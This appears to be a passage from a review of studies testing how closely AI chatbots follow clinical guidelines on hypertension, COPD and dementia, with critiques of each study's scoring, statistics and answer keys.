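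Two-thirds of the answers failed the criterion for bias and misinformation, which covers invented citations, wrong facts about drugs or trials, unsupported claims, and wording that favours one option without backing from the guideline. The totals do not separate these faults, so a failed answer may have contained a made-up reference rather than bad medical advice such as a wrong dose. At least 24 of Gemini's answers passed for accuracy but failed this criterion. Böyük and colleagues print two questions as worked examples, and all three chatbots passed every criterion except this one on both. One question asks how readings outside the clinic help to detect white-coat hypertension, in which a patient's blood pressure is high only in front of a doctor.

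The study also does not show convincingly that one chatbot was better than another. The only significant difference (p = 0.032) was in consistency, meaning that answers to related questions did not contradict each other. If the chatbots were equally good and the five criteria were independent, at least one criterion would show a difference that strong about one time in seven. The median total scores, out of 5, were 2 for ChatGPT, 4 for DeepSeek and 3 for Gemini, but the means implied by the pass rates were closer together and in a different order, at 2.5, 2.7 and 2.8 respectively.

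In *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models*, Polus and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in January 2026. They wrote 40 questions, some factual and some built around a patient. One physician marked each answer as correct, inaccurate (partly true, but incomplete or missing the point) or incorrect (contradicting the guideline).

Of 40 questions, ChatGPT and Gemini each answered 32 correctly (80%) and Claude answered 33 (82.5%). Across all 120 answers, 13 were inaccurate and 10 incorrect. The chatbots did well on definitions and treatment targets, and made most of their errors in complicated cases that required several steps or an exact risk cut-off. The one-question difference between them is too small to rank them, since a score of 80% on 40 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 65% to 90%.

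### Why the scores differ so much

The gap between the studies is probably wider than it looks. Polus and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was both comprehensive and consistent with the guideline. The equivalent in the earlier study would be an answer that passed for both accuracy and completeness, and no chatbot can have given such answers to more than 51% of the questions.

Newer models are the obvious explanation. The ESC published its guideline at the end of August 2024, so the models available in March 2025 had probably been trained mainly on text written before it. By January 2026, developers had had time to collect the guideline and much commentary on it.

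For the later study, Polus and colleagues chose only chatbots with web access. In one of Claude's answers, the words "Practice Nurse" appear in the middle of a sentence about high blood pressure in pregnancy. The summary in Practice Nurse has an almost identical sentence, so Claude most likely fetched that page and copied its label along with the text, even though the prompt had told it to rely strictly on the ESC guideline. Relying on a summary can introduce errors, and this one swaps the words "systolic" and "diastolic" when it gives the threshold for hypertension. Böyük and colleagues left their chatbots on the default settings, so those chatbots may or may not have searched the web.

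The prompts also differed. In every prompt, Polus and colleagues told the chatbot it was an expert cardiologist and named the 2024 ESC guideline. Böyük and colleagues entered their questions as written, and neither of the two questions they published mentions a guideline. When a question doesn't name a guideline, a chatbot may give an answer that is correct by American standards but wrong by European ones.

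Question type may explain some of the gap. Polus and colleagues worded their questions to have objective answers, and at least one was a yes-or-no question. The examples from the earlier study are open-ended questions, on which models generally do worse.

The remaining possibility is that the two tests were marked differently. The two cardiologists' high agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but it may have been a very severe one, as their verdicts on misinformation suggest. A single physician marked the later test, so it has no agreement figure to compare.

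The two studies differ in all these respects, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference affected the scores. Naming the guideline and being able to search for it probably mattered a great deal, because both help a chatbot find the recent document that the questions are about. Researchers could easily test this by giving the 75 older questions to one current model, with and without the guideline's name and with search on and off, and asking the original cardiologists to mark the answers blind. Until someone does, the lower scores may better indicate how well chatbots answer patients who use ordinary words and never mention the ESC, although those scores come from old models.

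### Three sets of answers criticised as too aggressive

Polus and colleagues conclude that the models have a "safety bias", meaning that they choose the most intensive treatment to reduce perceived risk, which could give patients more medicine than they need. The paper illustrates this with three questions and prints each chatbot's answers, so readers can compare them with the guideline.

One yes-or-no question was whether drug treatment is recommended for a 62-year-old man who has had a heart attack and whose blood pressure is "consistently 135/85 mmHg". All three chatbots answered yes. Polus and colleagues object that three months of lifestyle change should come first. That is the correct order of treatment, but the question was only whether drugs are recommended. The man's heart attack alone puts him in the high-risk group, for which the ESC recommends drugs from 130/80 if lifestyle change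 does not bring the pressure down.

The question also omits where the man's blood pressure was measured. If he took the readings at home, 135/85 already counts as hypertension, and he should start drugs promptly. The ESC's wording adds to the uncertainty. In one section, high-risk patients with elevated pressure "can be considered for" treatment, while in another their risk is high enough "to recommend" it. On balance, "yes" is the better answer and the answer key is wrong. The chatbots deserved at most a small deduction for omitting lifestyle advice. Only Gemini mentioned it, and it added that drugs could start at the same time.

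The second patient is the 61-year-old woman with diabetes, obesity and a reading of 133/69. The answer key correctly gives a conditional yes to drug treatment. ChatGPT was also right. It said to confirm the reading and improve her lifestyle first, and called her a candidate for drugs if her pressure stayed at 130/80 or above after that. Gemini correctly treated her diabetes as enough to make her high-risk, since she is over 60, but its answer was incomplete because it left out both confirming the reading and the three months of lifestyle change. Claude was wrong to advise starting drugs along with lifestyle changes instead of trying lifestyle changes first. According to Practice Nurse, the ESC sets three months as the maximum wait for people with diabetes, so a doctor may start drugs sooner, but one reading at a routine check-up is hardly enough reason to do so.

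The third patient is pregnant and has no symptoms. Her blood pressure is 166/121, then 162/100 on repeat. All three chatbots advised urgent admission to hospital. Polus and colleagues point out that the ESC rates admission only Class IIa in this situation, meaning it "should be considered". On that reading, the chatbots overstated the recommendation. Claude may have picked up the stronger wording from Practice Nurse, where admission is first "recommended" and then "required".

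The criticism that the advice was too aggressive is much less convincing. ACOG, the professional body of American obstetricians, treats a systolic pressure of 160 or a diastolic pressure of 110 in pregnancy as an emergency even without symptoms, and advises staff to confirm the reading within 15 minutes so that they can begin treatment. The woman's systolic pressure was still above 160 on the second reading, so few obstetricians would criticise a doctor for admitting her.

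Of the nine answers, only Claude's on the woman with diabetes clearly starts drugs too early. One answer is weak evidence of a general bias, although Polus and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models often sent patients to emergency care for problems a family doctor could have handled. A second marker might have caught the doubtful marks. If the physician failed all the answers on the heart attack patient and ChatGPT's answer on the woman with diabetes, correcting those marks would raise ChatGPT and Claude to 85% and Gemini to 82.5%.

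### Twelve treatment plans for one patient

Metzger, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, compared many more systems on a single question. In June 2025 they told 12 chatbots to act as a physician and write a treatment plan for a 50-year-old man with newly diagnosed stage 2 hypertension, the American term for a pressure of 140/90 or more. Six reviewers, a mix of medical students and faculty, marked the plans against the 2017 US guideline without knowing which chatbot had written them. That guideline sets some thresholds differently from the European one.

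The plans were mostly sound on the core treatment. They generally advised two first-line drugs, lifestyle changes, home blood pressure checks and a follow-up visit. Reviewers scored each plan from 1 to 3 on adherence to the guideline, on detail and clarity, and on what the study calls reliability and safety. These are the average scores for the top four systems and the bottom two.

| System | Fetches sources (RAG) | Adherence | Detail | Reliability and safety | Total out of 9 |
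|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Yes | 2.67 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 8.17 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.67 | 7.92 |
| Grok 3 | No | 2.67 | 2.83 | 1.75 | 7.25 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | No | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.17 | 6.42 |
| ClinicalKey AI | Yes | 1.75 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 4.75 |
| Dyna AI | Yes | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.75 |

ChatGPT followed the guideline most closely but came fourth overall, largely because of its score for reliability and safety. To earn all three points for reliability and safety, a plan had to cite a credible source and advise the user to see a health professional. Citing a source therefore raised the total regardless of the quality of the treatment advice. Without the reliability and safety score, ChatGPT and OpenEvidence tie at 5.25 out of 6.

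Visible references may also have led reviewers to give the plans higher marks on other measures. Metzger and colleagues suggest that such references give an answer authority regardless of its clinical accuracy. The researchers removed the chatbots' names from the plans but left other telltale phrases in place. They could have tested whether references affected the other marks by showing the same plan to some reviewers with its references and to others without them.

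They also propose that fetching sources affects the scores more than whether a company built the system for medicine. Their results make this doubtful, because the four systems that fetch sources (RAG systems) took the top two and bottom two places.

Another problem is that the prompt told chatbots to play the doctor. A chatbot in that role has little reason to tell the patient to see a doctor, but it lost a point for not doing so. OpenEvidence declined the original prompt as outside its scope, so the researchers gave it a version without the role-play.

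The reviewers often disagreed about adherence. Their intraclass correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the loose wording of the scale ("somewhat followed guidelines" earned 2 points) cannot have helped. This figure describes how far one can rely on a single reviewer, however, and the published scores are averages of six. A standard formula converts one into the other:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

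Here r is the reliability of one reviewer, k is the number of reviewers and R is the reliability of their average. With r = 0.42 and k = 6, R is 2.52 / 3.10, or about 0.81. The averages are therefore a fairly stable summary of how reviewers like these rated the 12 plans. But each system wrote only one plan, and a second plan from the same system might have scored quite differently.

The American guideline was updated in 2025, after the test. Metzger and colleagues note that the new edition does not change this patient's treatment, so the update alone should not affect the scores much. A man with a blood pressure of 135/85 would have made a less predictable test.

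### High blood pressure with another disease behind it

The hardest cases are in *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues, 2026). Secondary hypertension is high blood pressure caused by another identifiable disorder, such as a hormone-producing tumour or a narrowed kidney artery. The study puts it at 5–10% of cases, and McEvoy and colleagues at 10–35%, depending on the definition and the patients. Treating the cause can sometimes cure the hypertension. To find the cause, a doctor has to suspect that there is one, order tests in a sensible sequence and allow for the patient's existing drugs, which can distort the results.

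On 17 February 2026 the researchers gave ten vignettes, once each, to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. They prompted each model to act as a specialist in endocrinology and hypertension and to cover diagnosis, tests, treatment, follow-up and advice to the patient. Two endocrinologists and a cardiologist rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five aspects, including accuracy, safety and whether the proposed tests were worth doing.

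The median overall rating was 6.8 for Claude, 6.0 for GPT-5.2 and 5.2 for Gemini. If a rating of 5 or higher counts as adequate, Claude and GPT-5.2 were adequate in all 30 of their overall ratings, and Gemini in 19 of 30. Claude came first in nine of the ten cases. The exception was primary aldosteronism, the hormonal cause of hypertension for which the ESC advises doctors to consider testing, where the three models scored close together. Gökçay Canpolat and colleagues attribute the close scores to the diagnosis following a set algorithm. The gap between Claude and Gemini was widest, at 2.46 points, in Cushing's syndrome, an excess of the hormone cortisol. The models differed least in how well they avoided unnecessary tests.

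These ratings are less reliable than the clear ranking makes them seem. All three raters are co-authors of the paper, and a panel with the same mix of specialties wrote the cases. The researchers hid the models' names, but they acknowledge that an experienced user might recognise a model's style. In their significance tests, they treat the 30 ratings of each model as independent, although the ratings come from only ten cases. The paper describes a supplementary analysis as based on a checklist, but this analysis converts the same 1-to-7 ratings into passes and fails, so it does not independently confirm the results.

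The raters agreed with each other about as much as the reviewers in Metzger and colleagues' study, whose agreement on adherence was 0.42. The raters' figure of 0.72 applies to the average of three raters, and solving the formula above for a single rater gives about 0.46.

The raters compared answers with several international guidelines and with their own judgement of good practice, so a rating of 6.8 out of 7 does not measure adherence to any single guideline. No doctors answered the same ten cases, so the study cannot show whether a specialist would have scored higher or lower than Claude. None of the tests described here compares a chatbot's advice with what doctors actually prescribe.

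The rankings also change from study to study. Claude came eighth of 12 on Metzger and colleagues' single question, roughly level with its rivals on Polus and colleagues' 40 questions, and first on secondary hypertension. Each study used a different version of Claude and a different kind of task, so a doctor choosing a chatbot for blood pressure questions can infer little from the brand name.

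## How well do models follow COPD guidelines?

In the main test of chatbots on the GOLD report, six systems answered between 89.5% and 97.1% of the yes/no and multiple-choice questions correctly. Two studies of chatbots' answers to patients' questions found that they were rarely wrong but very often incomplete. These results don't directly show whether a chatbot can choose the right treatment for a particular patient, which takes several linked decisions.

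### From breathing test to inhaler

COPD diagnosis depends on a breathing test called spirometry. The patient inhales a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways, then blows into a device as hard and for as long as possible. The device measures how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). If FEV1 divided by FVC is below 0.7 despite the drug, air is leaving the lungs too slowly. GOLD's *Pocket Guide to COPD Diagnosis, Management, and Prevention* (2024) calls this result mandatory for a diagnosis. In its report for 2026, GOLD (2025) advises repeating the test on another day if the ratio is between 0.6 and 0.8, because natural variation can move it across the cut-off.

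The doctor then places a patient who is new to treatment in group A, B or E, based on symptoms and recent flare-ups. Symptoms count as troublesome at 10 or more points on a 40-point questionnaire (the CAAT) or at grade 2 or higher on a 0-to-4 breathlessness scale (the mMRC). *Application of GOLD 2023 Initial Inhalation Therapy Recommendations in COPD patients* (Deng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the groups as GOLD defined them in 2023.

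| Group | Symptoms | Flare-ups in the past year | First regular treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild | None, or one without a hospital stay | One bronchodilator |
| B | Troublesome | None, or one without a hospital stay | LABA + LAMA |
| E | Any | Two or more, or any that led to a hospital stay | LABA + LAMA, sometimes with an inhaled steroid |

LABAs and LAMAs are two families of long-acting bronchodilator, and they work better together than alone. An inhaled steroid reduces inflammation and helps to prevent flare-ups, mainly in patients with many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. GOLD advises doctors to consider adding one from the start in group E if the blood count is at least 300 cells per microlitre. (GOLD has since moved patients with a single moderate flare-up into group E, and Joszt (2026), in *COPD's Old Narrative Is Outdated, GOLD Leaders Say in 2027 Update*, reports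 that a LAMA is now the first drug for group A.)

Suppose that after a bronchodilator, a 68-year-old former smoker blows out 1.6 litres in the first second and 2.9 litres in all. His ratio is 0.55, which is low enough to confirm the obstruction without a second test. He scores 18 on the symptom questionnaire and needed steroid tablets for flare-ups twice in the past year. His symptoms alone would put him in group B, but the two flare-ups put him in group E. Because his eosinophil count is 350, his doctor should consider starting a LABA, a LAMA and an inhaled steroid together. With a count of 150, he would start on the two bronchodilators alone. Either way, he also needs a short-acting inhaler for quick relief.

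GOLD acknowledges that the evidence for these steps is limited. No high-quality trials support a strategy for first treating newly diagnosed patients, and the advice on starting with three drugs relies mostly on trials in people who were already taking some of them. An answer key that lists only "three drugs" for this man would therefore be more definite than the guideline.

### Ninety questions, asked every day for a week

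Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, prepared 90 questions on the 2025 GOLD report: 30 yes/no, 30 multiple-choice and 30 open. The questions covered diagnosis, assessment, drugs, other treatments, flare-ups and accompanying diseases. One researcher wrote them, and a senior lung specialist checked each answer against the report.

From 4 to 10 December 2025, the team asked six systems every question once a day, in a new session each time, and collected 3,780 answers. Five were chatbots, and the sixth, Manus, is an AI agent designed to carry out longer tasks. The team says it used default settings and no web browsing, so the systems had to rely on what they learned in training.

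An open answer earned 1 point if it fully agreed with GOLD, 0.7 if it gave the main recommendation but left out secondary details, and 0.3 if it missed or contradicted the main recommendation. The last column below counts only answers that earned the full point.

| System | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Both closed formats | Open, weighted score | Open, full marks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 80.5% |
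| Manus | 96.7% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 84.3% |
| Grok | 97.6% | 91.4% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 88.6% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 95.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% |

### Why the order changes with the format

Gemini came last on the closed questions and first on the open ones, while Kimi came first on the closed questions and fifth on the open ones. Al-waqeerah and colleagues see a "specialization gap", with Kimi, Grok and Manus better at retrieving facts and Gemini better at clinical reasoning. But Grok scored within 0.3 points of Gemini's 202.7 on the open questions, so it hardly fits that division. The four systems other than Kimi and Gemini also ranked in almost the same order on both kinds of question.

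Counting only full marks, Gemini did about equally well on open and closed questions, at 89.0% and 89.5%, although the weighted scores make it seem better at open ones. The other five models scored between 6 and 19 percentage points lower on open questions than on closed ones, which is the main reason the order changed.

Most of those lost marks were for omissions. Of the 1,260 open answers, 194 left out secondary details and only 18 missed or contradicted the main recommendation. The open score therefore mostly measures thoroughness, which gives an advantage to systems that write long answers, whereas yes/no questions are scored only on the verdict. Gemini may reason better than Kimi about COPD, or it may just mention more details. The paper does not report answer lengths, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

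The questions also differed between formats, so the 30 open topics may have been harder for Kimi regardless of format. Asking about the same recommendations in all three formats would remove this problem.

### How much 420 marks are worth

Each system's closed score comes from 420 marks, so the published 95% confidence intervals are narrow (86.2% to 92.1% for Gemini and 95.1% to 98.4% for Kimi). But the marks are not independent, because they come from 60 questions that were each asked seven times.

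Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of observations:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of marks, m is the number of times each question was asked, and ρ is the correlation between marks for the same question. All 420 marks would count if they were independent (ρ = 0), but only 60 would count if repeats always agreed (ρ = 1).

| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Effective number of marks | Gemini 3 | Kimi K1.5 |
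|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as published) | 420 | 86–92% | 95–98% |
| 0.5 | 105 | 82–94% | 92–99% |
| 1 | 60 | 79–95% | 89–99% |

The middle row is probably about right, judging by the daily totals. Gemini, for example, got between 51 and 56 of the 60 questions right each day. Across the six systems, the variance of the daily totals was about half what independent marks would produce, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5.

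On that estimate, Kimi is probably better than Gemini at answering questions about the report, but the order of the four systems between them is uncertain. Manus beat DeepSeek by 13 marks over the week, or about two questions a day. Al-waqeerah and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated answers were not fully independent, but argue that the findings were robust because every comparison between systems gave p < 0.001. However, the test that produced those p-values assumes independence. All six systems answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question, as Güngör Us and colleagues did in dentistry, could show more about their order than these intervals can.

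The repetition does show that the systems' performance was stable. None of them changed significantly over the week, in either closed or open answers.

### Marks and questions that flatter the systems

A system that contradicted GOLD in every open answer would still score 30%. This made little difference here because only 18 answers fell into the lowest category, and the researchers found that stricter and more lenient scales left the ranking unchanged. The 0.7 credit for an answer with omissions matters more. It raises DeepSeek's score from 73.8% to 91.8%, and whether it is reasonable depends on what counts as a secondary detail. For example, leaving out the instruction to repeat a borderline breathing test could give someone a lifelong diagnosis in error, though the instruction might seem like a detail.

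One researcher both asked the questions and marked the answers. The specialist who had checked the answer key then marked a sample of 90 open answers without seeing the researcher's marks, and gave the same mark every time. Doctors marking free text rarely agree completely. The sample would also have contained only one or two answers from the lowest category, so it provides little evidence of whether the two would agree on which answers contradict GOLD.

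The one yes/no question that the paper prints is whether the 2025 GOLD report states that workplace exposures account for 10–20% of symptoms or impairment consistent with COPD. Four systems answered yes, while DeepSeek and Grok answered no. The question tests recall of a statistic from one document, and a doctor could get it wrong and still treat patients correctly. The published scores do not separate such questions from questions about patient care.

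The document was also slightly out of date. GOLD had released its next edition about three weeks before the test began, according to HCPLive's *Breaking Down the 2026 GOLD Report, with Claus Vogelmeier, MD* (2025).

### Accurate but thin answers to patients' questions

Dai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating COPD care assistance*, tested three chatbots (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4.0 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot) on 40 patient questions in Chinese. They based the questions partly on what people asked in COPD education groups on the messaging service WeChat. Three lung specialists rated each answer for factual errors without knowing which chatbot had written it. They did not mark the answers against GOLD, so the results measure general accuracy more than guideline adherence.

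By majority vote, the specialists rated 90% of ERNIE's answers "good", compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 70% for ChatGPT-4.0. ERNIE's lead came entirely from background topics such as causes, diagnosis and outlook. Dai and colleagues suggest that ERNIE benefited from being optimised for Chinese.

| Answers rated "good" | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4.0 | ERNIE Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and prevention (20 questions) | 19 | 17 | 16 |
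| All other topics (20 questions) | 13 | 11 | 20 |

On treatment and prevention, ERNIE had the fewest good answers, although a difference of three questions could easily be chance. The specialists also agreed only weakly. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.37 and 0.49, while three raters who agree no more than chance would average about 0.33. One reason may be that the specialists rated most answers highly, so the ratings differed little from one answer to another.

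Even the good answers scored low for comprehensiveness. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.4 for ChatGPT-3.5, 1.5 for ChatGPT-4.0 and 2.0 for ERNIE. They rarely gave patients concrete steps, such as how to improve their inhaler technique or when to seek urgent care. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the two ChatGPT versions date from 2022 and 2023, so current chatbots may well give fuller answers.

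In *Evaluating ChatGPT as a Standalone Tool for Patient Education*, Yin, Riaz and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in English. They put 44 common patient questions to GPT-4o from three separate accounts. For each question, they took the answer that was substantially the same from at least two accounts and had it graded by two physicians, who judged nine answers complete and in line with guidelines, 35 correct but incomplete, and none wrong. Answers about treatment did worst, with only one of 11 complete. Some answers about diagnosis left out spirometry, the one test that GOLD calls mandatory.

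The researchers limited GPT-4o's answers to under 100 words because they wanted short answers that patients could use, but they also marked it down for omissions. They accept that the limit may have lowered the scores. It is probably not the whole explanation, since the chatbots in the Chinese study wrote longer answers that specialists still found incomplete. Still, the result of 9 out of 44 is a poor estimate of what GPT-4o could have told a patient without the limit.

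It was also hard to judge whether an answer was complete. The two physicians disagreed on 12 of the 44 answers, mostly about completeness, and a third physician decided. The paper reports a kappa of 0.62, but its counts don't support a figure that high. The physicians agreed that 26 answers were incomplete and six were complete. If one physician marked each of the other 12 complete and the other marked it incomplete, kappa is between 0.3 and 0.4. The finding that GPT-4o made no outright errors is therefore more reliable than the exact number of complete answers.

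### Choosing an inhaler for a described patient

None of these three papers gives a separate score for choosing an inhaler for a described patient. Al-waqeerah and colleagues recommend including vignettes in future tests. GOLD's rules suit vignettes well because changing a single fact can change the correct treatment. A tester could start with the 68-year-old former smoker and change one or two details at a time.

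| Change to the patient | What GOLD advises | Mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| His ratio is 0.68, not 0.55 | Repeat the breathing test on another day | Diagnosing COPD from one borderline result |
| He has had no flare-ups | Group B: LABA + LAMA | Adding a steroid because his eosinophil count is high |
| His eosinophil count is 150, not 350 | Group E: LABA + LAMA | Adding a steroid because he has had flare-ups |
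| His count is 150, and he has a flare-up while already taking LABA + LAMA | Check his inhaler technique and whether he takes the drugs, then add a steroid | Refusing the steroid because his count is below 300 |

The last case is the hardest because groups A, B and E apply only to a patient's first treatment. If a patient has a flare-up while taking two bronchodilators, an inhaled steroid may help from an eosinophil count of about 100. A model could state the 300 threshold correctly and still undertreat this man. Graders should record whether each error gives a patient too much medicine or too little.

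Doctors should answer the same vignettes as the models, because doctors often don't follow GOLD in practice. Deng and colleagues found that only 49.3% of patients in their Chinese study received a first inhaler that matched GOLD's advice.

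## How well do models follow dementia guidelines?

Researchers have barely tested whether models follow dementia guidelines. A review from July 2026 found only two studies of treatment advice, with 21 questions between them. Models do well on exam questions about dementia, and one matched specialists when screening clinic records for a new drug. But that screening used fixed criteria, whereas most dementia guidance depends on the type and stage of the disease, the patient's wishes and what the family can manage.

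### Advice that depends on the patient

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the dementia guideline for England, which covers assessment, drugs, distressed behaviour and support for carers. In its recommendations, "offer" is stronger than "consider". NICE's *Update information* (2018) lists only minor changes since the guideline came out in June 2018. In its *October 2025 exceptional surveillance of dementia* (2025), NICE looked at new evidence on several topics, including initial assessment, and decided not to update the recommendations.

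*Alzheimer's Association clinical practice guideline for the Diagnostic Evaluation* (Atri, Dickerson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a narrower American guideline, which covers diagnosing dementia and telling the patient. The Alzheimer's Association describes an evaluation that includes tests of thinking, a brain scan and laboratory tests for conditions that may contribute. Under its decision guide, doctors should identify the most likely underlying disease, because treatment, outlook and support all depend on it.

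Much of the assessment would convert easily into a checklist. NICE tells doctors to take a history from the patient and, if possible, from someone who knows them well, then examine the patient, order blood and urine tests and give a short cognitive test. They should not rule out dementia solely because the score is normal. Before referring the patient to a specialist, they should investigate reversible causes such as depression, delirium and drugs that impair thinking.

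It is harder to write an answer key for questions about treatment. Donepezil and two related drugs, together called cholinesterase inhibitors, can ease symptoms for a time, but whether a patient should take one depends on the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | NICE's advice on cholinesterase inhibitors |
|---|---|
| Mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease | Recommended as an option |
| Alzheimer's disease that has become severe during treatment | Do not stop because of severity alone, and offer a second drug, memantine, as well |
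| Mild to moderate dementia with Lewy bodies, which also affects movement | Offer donepezil or rivastigmine |
| Vascular dementia, caused by poor blood supply to the brain | Consider only if the patient may also have Alzheimer's or a Lewy body disease |
| Frontotemporal dementia, which often changes behaviour or language first | Do not offer |

Recommendations on distressed behaviour depend on even more conditions. Suppose a man with Alzheimer's disease hits out when his wife helps him undress. NICE tells the doctor to look first for causes such as pain, delirium or poor care, and to offer changes to his activities and surroundings. The doctor should offer an antipsychotic drug only if the man might harm himself or someone else, or if agitation, hallucinations or delusions cause him severe distress. The doctor should then use the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time and reassess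 him at least every six weeks. If the man had dementia with Lewy bodies, the same drug could make his movement worse or cause a severe reaction. A vignette that leaves out any of these facts has no single right answer, and the best reply might be to ask questions.

NICE recommends training carers to respond to changes in behaviour, communicate and look after their own health. It also recommends tailoring this support to each carer, so two good answers to the same question could have little in common. This may be one reason models scored low on dementia in Kabak and colleagues' test of all four conditions.

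The newest drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. They can slow decline in the early stages but can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. NICE's dementia recommendations do not mention them. The European Union authorised both in 2025, but only for people with no more than one copy of the ApoE ε4 gene variant (Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026, *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*). A doctor therefore needs an ApoE test before prescribing either drug, although NICE tells doctors not to use that test to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. If a model advises an ApoE test, the marker has to know whether the test is for diagnosis or for prescribing one of these drugs.

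### Twenty-one questions about treatment

*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests of language models on Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that often comes before dementia. The search covered work published from January 2023 to April 2026, and only 11 studies qualified from the 728 records screened. Three studies dealt with diagnosis, eight with educating patients and carers, and two with treatment (two studies covered two topics each). Only two studies counted hallucinations (information the model had made up), and none tested a model in actual care.

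The review concludes that chatbots' treatment advice was better than a search engine's but worse than a guideline's. This conclusion is based almost entirely on the smaller of the two treatment studies.

Maiti, Mah-e-Fatima and colleagues, in *AI based chatbots vs. traditional search*, took three questions from a European guideline published in 2020:

- whether patients living at home should have regular follow-up in a memory clinic
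- whether managing vascular risk factors, such as high blood pressure, slows dementia
- whether mild painkillers should be used for behavioural symptoms

In April and May 2024, ChatGPT-3.5 and ThinkAny, an AI search engine, each answered every question once. Google's first result for each question was also included. Seven dementia researchers rated these answers and the guideline's own text from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, relevance, simplicity and usefulness. The guideline averaged about 4.5, the two AI tools 4.0 to 4.3, and Google 3.1 to 3.7.

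These scores do not measure guideline adherence, because a clear and useful answer can earn a high rating even if it contradicts the guideline. ThinkAny's answer to the second question, which Maiti and colleagues call accurate, was that controlling vascular risk factors could slow dementia. However, NICE tells doctors not to offer blood pressure drugs or statins specifically to slow Alzheimer's disease, except in a trial.

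The statistics are also doubtful. If all seven raters preferred the guideline to Google, an exact test on the seven pairs of ratings would give a p-value of 2/2⁷, or about 0.016, the lowest possible. Maiti and colleagues report 0.00096 for one such comparison, presumably because they counted several ratings from each person as independent.

The other 18 treatment questions come from *Evaluating Large Language Models for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which put 72 open questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Kimi in English and Chinese. Five health professionals and five care partners rated the answers from 1 to 5, apparently without a guideline as the answer key. Adiniaev and colleagues report that accuracy on the treatment questions ranged from 3.93 for Kimi to 4.67 for ChatGPT in English. The study compared the chatbots only with one another, so it cannot show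 whether they did better than a search engine or worse than a guideline.

In *Assessing the role of Large Language Models in Mild Cognitive Impairment Management*, Xiao, Pan and Jiang (2025) found that English answers scored higher than Chinese ones for specificity across all 72 questions (3.96 against 3.66). They attribute this to the larger supply of English training text, but different people rated the two languages, so the English panel may have been more generous. Care partners found the answers harder to act on than professionals did (3.72 against 4.04), though the two groups rated accuracy about the same.

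### Exam questions, a vignette and a panel of neurologists

Larger tests exist, but they examine general knowledge of dementia. *ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026) gave 33 models 1,352 dementia questions from seven public sets of medical questions. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered 93.3% correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 89.6% correctly.

Some of the models had probably been trained on the test questions, a risk that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. On the largest set, with 1,148 questions, the small model Llama 3.3 8B scored 92.5% and GPT-5.2 scored 89.8%. On the next largest, with 98 questions, Llama scored only 68.4%, while GPT-5.2 scored 88.8%. Llama should have done well on both sets if its higher score on the first came from better knowledge of dementia.

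Cassar, Galea and Ferry (2026), in *Evaluating the Clinical Decision-Making Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Common Geriatric Syndromes*, came closer to testing a model against guidelines. They told GPT-5 to follow NICE and British Geriatrics Society guidance on seven vignettes. In the one dementia vignette, a 79-year-old retired teacher had grown forgetful over 18 months but still lived independently. Five consultant geriatricians each gave the answer up to two points on every criterion. Their scores added up to 9 out of 10 for agreement with guidelines but only 7 for completeness.

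The geriatricians noted two omissions. GPT-5 did not mention screening for alcohol or other substance misuse, which can impair thinking. It also recommended drugs such as donepezil without saying that the doctor should first rule out a history of slow heart rhythms, which these drugs can make worse. NICE's dementia recommendations do not list either check, so an answer could follow them and still leave out something a careful geriatrician would want. This was one answer to one vignette, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle other patients.

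The Chinese study *Performance of domestic large language models and neurologists in question-answering* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because it gave doctors the same questions as the models. The researchers wrote 25 questions about exercise for people with mild cognitive impairment. Twelve neurologists of four ranks answered them, and five models answered each one three times. Three senior neurologists marked the answers against the best available evidence.

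| Who answered | Questions on which the answer fully matched the evidence |
|---|---|
| Chief physicians | 24 of 25 |
| Associate chief physicians | 22 of 25 |
| Attending physicians | 21 of 25 |
| Kimi-K2, the best model | 21 of 25 |

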